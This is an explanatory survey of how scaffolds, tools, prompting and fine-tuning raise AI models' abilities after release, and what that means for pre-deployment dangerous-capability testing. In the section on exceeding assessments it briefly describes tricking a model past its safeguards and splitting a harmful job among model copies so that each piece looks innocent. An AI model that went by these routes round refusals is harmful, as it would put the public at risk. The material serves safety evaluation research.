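# Improvements to AI models after release and the adequacy of pre-deployment testing

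## What is tested before release and what can change afterwards

A large AI model consists of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. The leading developers test a new model for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, before they sell access to it or publish its weights for anyone to download. They use the results to decide whether to release the model and with which protections. The tests and the resulting judgement of risk make up the pre-deployment assessment.

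After release, people who took no part in training the model can make it more capable by writing better software around it, connecting it to new tools, paying for more attempts at each problem or training it further. How far the pre-release assessment still holds after such changes is an open question in AI safety.

### What an assessment measures

Nobody can test a model's weights on their own. Given some text, a language model only produces probabilities for the next small piece of text. Everything else the system does comes from a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls when it acts or stops. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) lists several parts of a harness, including the standing instructions the model receives before any task, tool definitions, long-term memory, logs, and the division of work among sub-agents (further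 copies of the model with narrower jobs).

An evaluator always tests a particular configuration, meaning one set of weights inside one scaffold, with certain tools and a certain budget. The budget covers time, the number of attempts and inference compute, which is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. The evaluator then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra protection.

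A recent example is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, a US developer. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and deploy known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Nobody can test for either directly, so the company uses indirect measures. On two long, end-to-end virology tasks, a score above 0.80 counts as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, the mark is 0.221, the average score of human experts. Experts in biological and chemical defence also tried to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and rated that help from 0 to 4. Biologists working with specialists in language models had 16 hours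 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Based on these results, the company decided to treat the model as having reached the lower threshold and judged, with some stated uncertainty, that it had not reached the higher one.

Those settings were all choices. With a better search tool, or 160 hours instead of 16, the same weights would have formed a different configuration, and the assessment would apply to it only indirectly. The weights also varied a little. The human testers generally used an earlier snapshot of the model (a copy from partway through training) without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

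For long autonomous work, evaluators often report a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon also depends on the configuration tested, and a scaffold that doesn't keep track of progress on a long task will shorten it.

### One task, with and without a scaffold

Suppose a company's billing program, spread over 600 files, miscalculates the tax on refunds. The task is to fix the error so that the program passes all its automated tests.

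Without a scaffold, a person pastes the description of the fault into a chat window, along with as many files they guess are relevant as fit into the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The model writes a plausible correction in one go, but the correction calls a function by the wrong name because the person did not paste the file that defines it. The correction fails the checks, which ends the attempt.

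A scaffold can let a model with the same weights search the files, edit them and run the checks. The model searches for "refund", opens four files, makes its edit and runs the checks, which fail with an error message that names the missing function. It searches for the function, finds the right name, corrects the line and runs the checks again. If the job takes a long time, the model writes notes to a file so that the scaffold can clear the context and load the notes back in. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* calls the file system the most basic part of a harness because a model can work directly only on what fits in its context, and files can hold the rest.

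An evaluator who ran only the chat-window version would correctly record a failure but would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot fix such faults. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. The "elicitation gap" is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do with more elicitation.

### Five kinds of enhancement

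A scaffold is an example of a post-training enhancement, a technique that improves a model after its initial large training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these techniques into five kinds. The last column of the table shows what an outsider needs to apply each one. A paid interface here means an account that lets the user's own software send text to the model and receive its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

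| Kind | Plain example | What an outsider needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | The model hands a sum to a calculator | A paid interface, if the model can already call tools; otherwise fine-tuning |
| Prompting | The user puts a few solved problems before the real one, or asks the model to think step by step | A paid interface |
| Scaffolds | A program splits a job among copies of the model and keeps a memory for them | A paid interface |
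| Choosing among answers | The model solves a problem many times and a program submits the most common answer | A paid interface |
| Data for fine-tuning | The model writes coding puzzles and solutions, a program keeps the solutions that work, and the model trains on them | The weights, or a fine-tuning service from the developer |

These kinds of improvement overlap. Many scaffolds also generate several candidate answers and pick one. A scaffold in the broad sense includes the tools and the prompt, which Davidson and colleagues list as separate kinds.

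Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of data, is also used in techniques listed in other rows of the table. For some of the tool techniques in the 2023 survey, researchers had to fine-tune a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar before it could benefit from them. Developers now commonly build tool use into their models, so a user can often just describe a new tool in the prompt. Some methods of choosing among answers also need fine-tuning to produce a verifier, a model that scores the answers.

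Developers decide whether users can fine-tune a model without having its weights. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that AI companies often let customers fine-tune models on their own data. A company that offers this service can inspect the data and refuse a customer. It has no such control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

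Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but most of the techniques in the table require only an ordinary account. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues saw the techniques as a distinctive problem for governance. They compared them using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique.

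### Four ways a model can exceed its assessment

When a released model does something dangerous that testing did not reveal, it may already have had the ability when it was tested. The test scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or nobody may have tried the right prompt. Users have often found abilities that developers overlooked. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of step-by-step prompting, in which adding a few words to the prompt made existing models markedly better at solving problems.

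Alternatively, outsiders may have added the ability later. Fine-tuning a model on laboratory records that the developer never had adds something new to the weights. Connecting a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals, an example Davidson and colleagues mention, does not change the weights but makes possible something that was not possible before.

If someone writes a better scaffold a year after release and the model can now repair the billing program, it can be hard to say whether the evaluators missed the ability or the scaffold added it. In most cases, this depends on whether the evaluators could have used the technique when they tested the model or nobody had invented it yet. The answer affects the remedy, because more thorough testing before release will find overlooked abilities, but evaluators can only guess at the effect of techniques that do not exist yet.

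When the developer makes a new version, by contrast, it knows that it is changing the model and can assess the new version before releasing it. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. Small updates under an unchanged name are harder to handle, because somebody has to decide how large an update must be before the old assessment no longer applies.

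Finally, someone may get past the safeguards. This changes which requests the model will answer, but not its abilities. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, have identical weights. Fable, the version for general use, has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxes in Mythos for vetted people and organisations. A user who tricks Fable into answering a forbidden question gets an answer that the weights could have produced on the day of release.

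Safeguards can still distort a measurement of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this happened when outsiders tested the earlier Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screened every prompt for sensitive subjects. Flagged prompts never reached the model. The system either refused them or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores reflected the safeguards as well as the model. This is why developers test for dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, though that does not fully solve the problem. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

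A scaffold can also affect a model's willingness to help. If it splits a harmful job into small pieces, each copy of the model may get a piece that looks innocent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how question format and scaffold choice alter a model's measured safety, predicts this problem for tests on weapons and hacking, and puts such tests at the top of its list for further research. A new scaffold can therefore both raise a model's ability and weaken its refusals, and it may be hard to tell from the outcome alone how much each contributed.

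### The argument and where it came from

The case against relying on a single assessment is that a test shows only what one configuration did on one date. After release, people can change the scaffold, tools, prompts and budget, and with an open-weight model they can also change the weights. A low score therefore establishes a minimum for the model's ability but not a maximum. A developer can honestly find that a model is below a capability threshold, and the model can later cross that threshold without any further action by the developer.

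This argument seems logically sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how large the later gains are compared with the gap between the model's measured ability and the threshold. A model that fails at every early step of making a weapon may stay harmless through years of better scaffolds, while the next improvement may be enough to push a model just below the threshold over it.

Two papers from 2023 set out the concern. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) asked developers to examine separately what a model can do and what it tends to do. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. They also argued that evaluation will often have to continue after deployment, because users may find new applications or ways of prompting,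 the model may end up working among other AI agents, and the developer may update it.

Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues used the term "post-deployment enhancements" for modifications to a model after its first deployment, and warned that these could cause jumps in capability that nobody had accounted for. They compared the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. They added that most tools at the time had been designed for people, and that companies might start building tools for models, which would improve the whole system while the model itself hardly changed.

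They therefore proposed that developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and again before any large update, though they conceded that "large" still needed a definition. Where an assessment had found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, they suggested careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months before anyone called the model safe. They also proposed that developers keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice, and they advised against open release until it appeared sufficiently safe, because published weights cannot be recalled.

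These arguments relied more on examples than on measurements. At the end of the same year, Davidson and colleagues set out to measure the gains, and they included enhancements that developers apply before release. They also suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures would start below the level of capability known to be dangerous, to leave room for later improvements.

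## Compute-equivalent gain as a common unit

Researchers test language models on hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and the scores have no common unit. Ten more percentage points on competition mathematics may reflect a much larger improvement than ten more on a general-knowledge quiz, and some benchmarks don't use percentages. This makes it hard to compare, for example, the improvement from giving a model a calculator with the improvement from a better prompt, so Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain. They chose training compute as the unit because performance on most benchmarks rises fairly predictably as a developer uses more of it.

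The study came out in December 2023 and covers techniques from 2020 to 2023. Many of the results come from GPT-3 and PaLM, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. The numbers are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

### From test scores to a multiple of compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model whose training used compute C, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
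2. Measure the performance p∗ of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p∗.
4. Divide C' by C to get the gain.

All the training should be compute-optimal, meaning the developer divides the compute between model size and amount of data to get the best performance.

Step 3 is the hard one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other people's papers, which often report only two or three sizes of model. Usually they could find only that a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. In that case C' must exceed the larger model's training compute by an unknown amount, so the result is only a lower bound.

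One such bound comes from an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics problems, published in 2021. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve the problems and fine-tuned a copy as a verifier. For each test problem, the solving model wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The smaller model's exact size is 6.7 billion parameters, so the larger one took about 26 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain from the verifier is therefore greater than 26.

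Some papers also report how much a known increase in compute helps, which makes it possible to estimate the compute-equivalent gain. In 2023, OpenAI researchers changed how they trained the verifier. The old kind learned only from whether the final answer was right, so it also learned to approve bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. For the new kind, people marked each step of each solution. This process-based feedback added about 8 percentage points. With the old kind of verifier, the smaller model scored 52% and a model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72%.

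Davidson and colleagues assumed a log-linear relationship, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. If a 20-point improvement requires 200 times as much compute, one point requires 200^(1/20), or about 1.3 times as much, and 8 points require 200^(8/20), or about 8 times as much, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 8. This estimate relies on two models and an assumed straight line between them, and it is sensitive to small changes in the score. An improvement of 6 points would have given a gain of about 5, and an improvement of 10 points a gain of about 14.

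### What the 2023 survey found

The table shows some of the results. The third column gives the compute for any fine-tuning as a share of the original training compute. The last column gives the relative compute for each use, where 1 means no extra compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Inference cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; about 1 (no gain) on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
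| Solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one group of language tests; about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold, LATS, that explores many possible actions | Above 10 on short programming tasks | None | 80 |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Above 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
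| Process-based feedback, compared with an ordinary verifier | About 8 on harder mathematics | 0.001% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own coding puzzles | Above 22 on coding | 0.04% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science; above 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | 1 |

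Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, and 0.05% of that is $25,000. Some improvements needed no extra compute at inference, while others needed 100 times as much or more. That increase matters a great deal to a company with millions of users but much less to someone who wants to solve one problem.

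These costs leave out human work. The process-based verifier needed 800,000 judgements of individual steps, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

The gains are also narrower than those from more training compute, which tends to improve a model at almost everything. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic. A tool may not help even with its intended task, as in the translation result, where the model translated no better with a translation tool. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure and thought the estimates were informative mainly in aggregate.

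### Where the conversion breaks down

The gain depends as much on the plain model as on the enhancement. The figure of 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little data for its size. It performed worse than its compute should have allowed, which made it easier for a smaller model using step-by-step reasoning to overtake it. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic and got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. These benchmarks also included less mathematics, which probably explains part of the drop. On the eighth, the calculation gave 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. That result is meaningless because the larger plain model had scored below the smaller one on that benchmark, so the fitted line sloped the wrong way.

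Even a single baseline score can be uncertain. The gain above 10 for LATS comes from a comparison in which GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beat GPT-4 without it. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos collected four published scores for plain GPT-4 on the same programming benchmark (67, 80, 82 and 87). GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9, which beats the first three but falls just short of the fourth. If 87 is the right baseline, the comparison doesn't support the bound of 10. They also learned from the scaffold's developers that LATS multiplied inference compute by about 168, roughly double the estimate in the 2023 survey.

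Selective reporting probably biases the estimates upwards. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a much larger model when the comparison favors their technique.

A more basic problem is that the gain becomes enormous when extra training barely improves the plain model, whether or not the enhancement is especially good. This happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat plain PaLM with 540 billion, which gives a gain above 67. Davidson and colleagues also tried to find the exact gain by fitting a log-linear curve to PaLM's scores. They got 1,700 for fine-tuning alone, and 1,200,000 when the model also solved each problem many times and submitted its most common answer.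 On an easier set of school problems, the same combination had a gain of 6.

To see how a number like 1,200,000 can arise, suppose that ten times more compute adds 4 points to the plain model's score, and that the enhancements add 24 points. If the straight line holds, the plain model would need six tenfold increases in compute, or a million times more, to gain the same 24 points. But nobody has measured scores that far along the line, and the plain model's score might start to climb much faster after one or two of those increases. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that the log-linear curve did not fit the real behaviour.

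Compute-equivalent gain cannot be calculated for most agents. A bare model cannot run a program, browse a website or store a memory however much it is trained, so there is no training compute C' at which it would match an agent on tasks that need these abilities. Davidson and colleagues gave no gain for most of the scaffolds they described. LATS was an exception because a bare model can also write a short function in one go. They suggested comparing one agent design with another, but found little data for this. The gap is serious because a scaffold is one of the easiest things for an outsider to change after release.

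### Later measurements

Davidson and colleagues asked for controlled experiments that used one family of models and fitted a proper curve to the plain scores. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) came close to this for retrieval in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. They trained five models with increasing amounts of compute and tested each with and without retrieval on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. The documents came from the models' training datasets.

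The average compute-equivalent gain was 4.9. It was 5.3 for the smallest model and 7.2 for the next, then fell steadily to 2.9 for the largest, which had about 130 times the compute of the smallest. The average was 6.2 in science and technical subjects and 2.5 in the humanities. Removing documents that overlapped with the exam questions made little difference, so the models were not simply looking up the answers.

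Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often benefited more from enhancements, and this was true of step-by-step reasoning. The gain from retrieval, however, first grew with model size and then shrank at the largest sizes tested. This makes it hard to apply such numbers to a frontier model, since even the largest model in the experiment used less than a twentieth of the compute that Davidson and colleagues estimated for GPT-4.

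Reasoning training is newer than the 2023 survey. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach the model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and got a gain of about 9 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave gains from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. Roughly a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement.

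Using two of Anthropic's models, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking when the model is in use. These are halves on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10 is the product of two factors of about 3. An outsider with an ordinary account can change only the second factor, by paying for more thinking. The split is rough, partly because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed in those terms.

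A further problem with the unit, exposed by work on pre-training, is that the gain can change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. It compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The experiments were small, and the paper leaves out post-training and scaffolds, though it notes that gains from scaffolds might also depend on scale.

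They measured how much less compute the better method needs, whereas the 2023 survey measured how much more the plain model needs. Davidson and colleagues had pointed out that the two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. A claim that an enhancement "is worth 5x" is therefore incomplete without the model size, the benchmark and the plain method used for comparison.

Training compute remains a fairly good way to compare leading models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance differences among frontier models, but less among other models.

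But a developer can now spend extra compute in different ways. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that divided a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning, using small models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. As the budget grew, the best split gave a smaller share to pre-training. This complicates step 3 of the original method, because C' now depends on whether the plain model's hypothetical extra compute goes into pre-training alone or into the best mixture of the two.

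### Why the gains cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the gains in the 2023 table does not reliably give the gain from combining techniques, because the gains come from different benchmarks and the techniques may prevent the same mistakes. If a calculator has already fixed the model's arithmetic, a verifier has fewer wrong sums to reject. The table lists gains of more than 20 for tools, 26 for solved examples, 9 for step-by-step reasoning and 26 for a verifier, and their product is more than 120,000. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain would often be much lower than the product, but had too little data to check.

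DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, shows how uneven the gains from added techniques can be. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with 1 billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six slightly lowered the score when they were added. Together, the six had a compute-equivalent gain of about 6.

In their pre-training experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured the improvements both separately and together. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

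The shortfall does not always occur, though. Fang and colleagues combined retrieval with majority voting on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that the score improvements roughly added up. On the curve they fitted for MMLU, voting alone has a gain of 2.1, and retrieval with a second model to re-sort the documents has a gain of about 3.6. The product is 7.5, and the score with both techniques corresponds to a gain of about 8.1. The two techniques probably overlap little because voting mostly removes random errors while retrieval supplies missing facts. Evaluators therefore need to do more than test each enhancement separately, because those results don't show which combinations will work well together.

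The compute that enhancements use is more predictable than the gains they produce. If step-by-step reasoning makes each answer ten times longer, running a verifier that chooses among 100 such answers also takes about ten times as much compute.

### A forecast for a fixed model

Safety assessors need to know how fast the total gain grows after the developer has fixed the weights. Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast this in 2024, as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI, for a model whose weights someone had published or stolen. They counted only enhancements that use at most 10% of the original training compute and at most 100 times the normal inference compute, though some of their entries, such as LATS, exceeded the inference limit.

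They started from the gains in the 2023 survey, added some of their own, and lowered most of them to reflect an "average task". For example, they estimated a web browser's gain at 20 for answering questions but only 8 for the average task, because it helps less with other kinds of work. They then reduced the gains of techniques that overlapped. A tool technique with a gain of 7 counted as 7^0.3, or about 1.8, because earlier tools already provided much of the same benefit.

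This gave a running total for each of the five kinds of enhancement. By late 2023 the totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. To combine them, they counted the largest total in full, raised the second to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on:

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000

Plain multiplication would have given about 860 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of 0.6, which was based on judgement and a few spot checks.

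With this formula, the total gain grew about tenfold per year. With a constant of 0.3 it grew about fourfold per year, and with 0.8 about fortyfold. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, with good reason. The inputs were mostly educated guesses, and at least one is hard to follow. The running total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique that, by their own discount, should have added nothing. Spending on enhancements was also rising, so part of the apparent growth came from people buying more inference compute. But the list surely missed some enhancements, and Lifland and colleagues guessed that these errors would roughly cancel out.

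The trend can't continue indefinitely for one model either. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming through enhancements alone. At some point the model's weights limit further gains, and the researchers could not tell from their data where that limit lies.

This forecast is different from estimates of general software progress, although those include a similar number. They track the compute needed to train a new model that matches an older one. Better pre-training data, for example, can reduce that compute but can't improve weights that somebody has already downloaded. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine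 Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher rate, as its title suggests.

For post-training alone, Epoch AI lists only three estimates: the 2023 survey, the tenfold gain from reasoning training, and an informal figure of threefold per year from Anthropic, given without explanation. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to work out a reliable trend.

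Lifland and colleagues came to doubt compute-equivalent gain as a unit, partly because a very high gain may only mean that more training has stopped helping. They tentatively recommended that future work keep the base model fixed, try combinations of enhancements on it, and track the raw scores, preferably on benchmarks close to the dangerous abilities.

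## How much a better scaffold raises a fixed model's score

Comparing a fixed model's raw scores across scaffolds, as Lifland and colleagues recommended, avoids the problems of compute-equivalent gain and also works for agents. Researchers have run many such experiments, most of them in 2026 and most on programming tasks. The results look contradictory. In some experiments, changing the scaffold adds 30 or even 50 percentage points to a model's score, while in others it changes the score no more than rerunning the same test does.

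### The developer's share and the outsider's share

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published an early experiment of this kind in March 2024. It wanted to estimate roughly how much modest extra work could improve a model's abilities after an evaluation. Its staff assembled 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 groups, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering hard questions with a browser. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task, and extra tokens no longer helped by that point.

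METR's staff ran successive versions of GPT-4 in one basic scaffold, which only let the model run commands and Python code. The version with only pre-training solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. OpenAI's post-training therefore added 26 points (the figures are rounded), about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

The staff then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. Their strongest agent had better prompts, tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that they had trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The agent solved 38% of the tasks, an 8-point gain that was not statistically significant. Two open-source agents of the time did worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

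On this evidence, the developer produces most of the gain, and outsiders add little once the developer has trained the model to work as an agent. But this division is approximate. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% figure is probably too low. Its staff also had no access to the weights and left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. They expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

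The 26 points also include OpenAI's work before GPT-4's first release. With a raw open-weight model, outsiders could do that work themselves.

### What lies behind the largest gaps

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a much larger gap from a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with automated tests that check each solution. "High elicitation" can cover many choices at once, so a single pair of scores can't show which of them contributed to the 29-point gain.

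Starace's own experiment is better controlled. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the second, the model wrote a plan before it had any tools, then carried it out. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress.

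The biggest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault. About a fifth of Opus's runs on the harder questions in the two planning scaffolds did not finish, nearly all because of this fault. Counting the unfinished runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. Doing so understates the planning scaffolds' performance, but leaving the runs out could overstate it if the fault was more common on hard questions. For GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, the gap was 6 points.

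The study has two other weaknesses. To limit costs, Starace ran every model with reasoning turned off, contrary to the original plan. A scaffold that makes the model plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so some of its disadvantage may come from the tools rather than how it organised the work.

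The largest gap came from a poor method of passing the model's fixes to the test. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran OpenClaw, a widely used general-purpose agent, with the open-weight model GLM 5.1 on 350 software problems. In the bare setup, the model had to write each fix as a patch, a text that lists the changed lines in a strict format. It solved 19.3% of the problems, and the testing program could not apply 69.1% of its patches. In the full setup, the model edited the files directly and the testing program generated the patch from those edits, which raised the score to 71.2%.

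The model could already solve most of these problems, so an ordinary fault like this can create a larger elicitation gap than any clever scaffold design.

With the connection fixed, Zheng and colleagues compared seven scaffolds and averaged three runs of each. The best and worst scaffolds scored about 10 points apart for GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points apart for Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent, a scaffold designed to save tokens, scored worst with all three models. Without GenericAgent and a revised version of it, the gaps shrink to about 4, 6 and 10 points respectively.

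In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider range of work, including business operations. They tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, running each combination once. For nine of the models, the average score differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffold. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points because its score fell sharply in two scaffolds, partly because it chose unsuitable tools and did not always resume the task after correcting a failed tool call.

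Fine-tuning can also make a model depend on one scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open-weight models fine-tuned on records of agents working in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. One of these models solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 25.2% and 14.0%, respectively. Another fine-tuned model fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in the OpenCode scaffold, which could not read the format of the model's tool requests.

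Many of the largest gaps therefore come from a poor match between a model and one of the scaffolds. They show how far a model's test score can fall below what it achieves with a suitable scaffold, but not how far a new scaffold could raise its score above the result of a competent test.

### Swapping one working scaffold for another

When both scaffolds work properly with the model, the differences in score are usually much smaller. In the most careful comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) pointed out that earlier studies had not compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

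Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding product), OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Repeating the run also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%. The table shows the percentage solved of 445 easier tasks, with two figures where they ran the same model and scaffold twice.

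| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 of the tasks) | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |

The clear exception is Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, and 34 of its attempts ended that way, all but one of which failed. Yet OpenCode was the best scaffold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs. Liu and Han concluded that which scaffold is better depends on the model.

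They also calculated that in a test of only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points, which is larger than many published gains, would be statistically significant only about half the time.

METR got a similar result for time horizons in February 2026. Some people had doubted its measurements because it mostly used its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which their developers tune for their own models. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them.

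METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data to see how much chance could affect the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them to work with a person who checks the output, and METR's tests have no such person. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report and an offer to do more. METR also called its connections to the two products rough. It did rule out a shortage of tokens for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, since quadrupling the token budget barely changed the model's time horizon.

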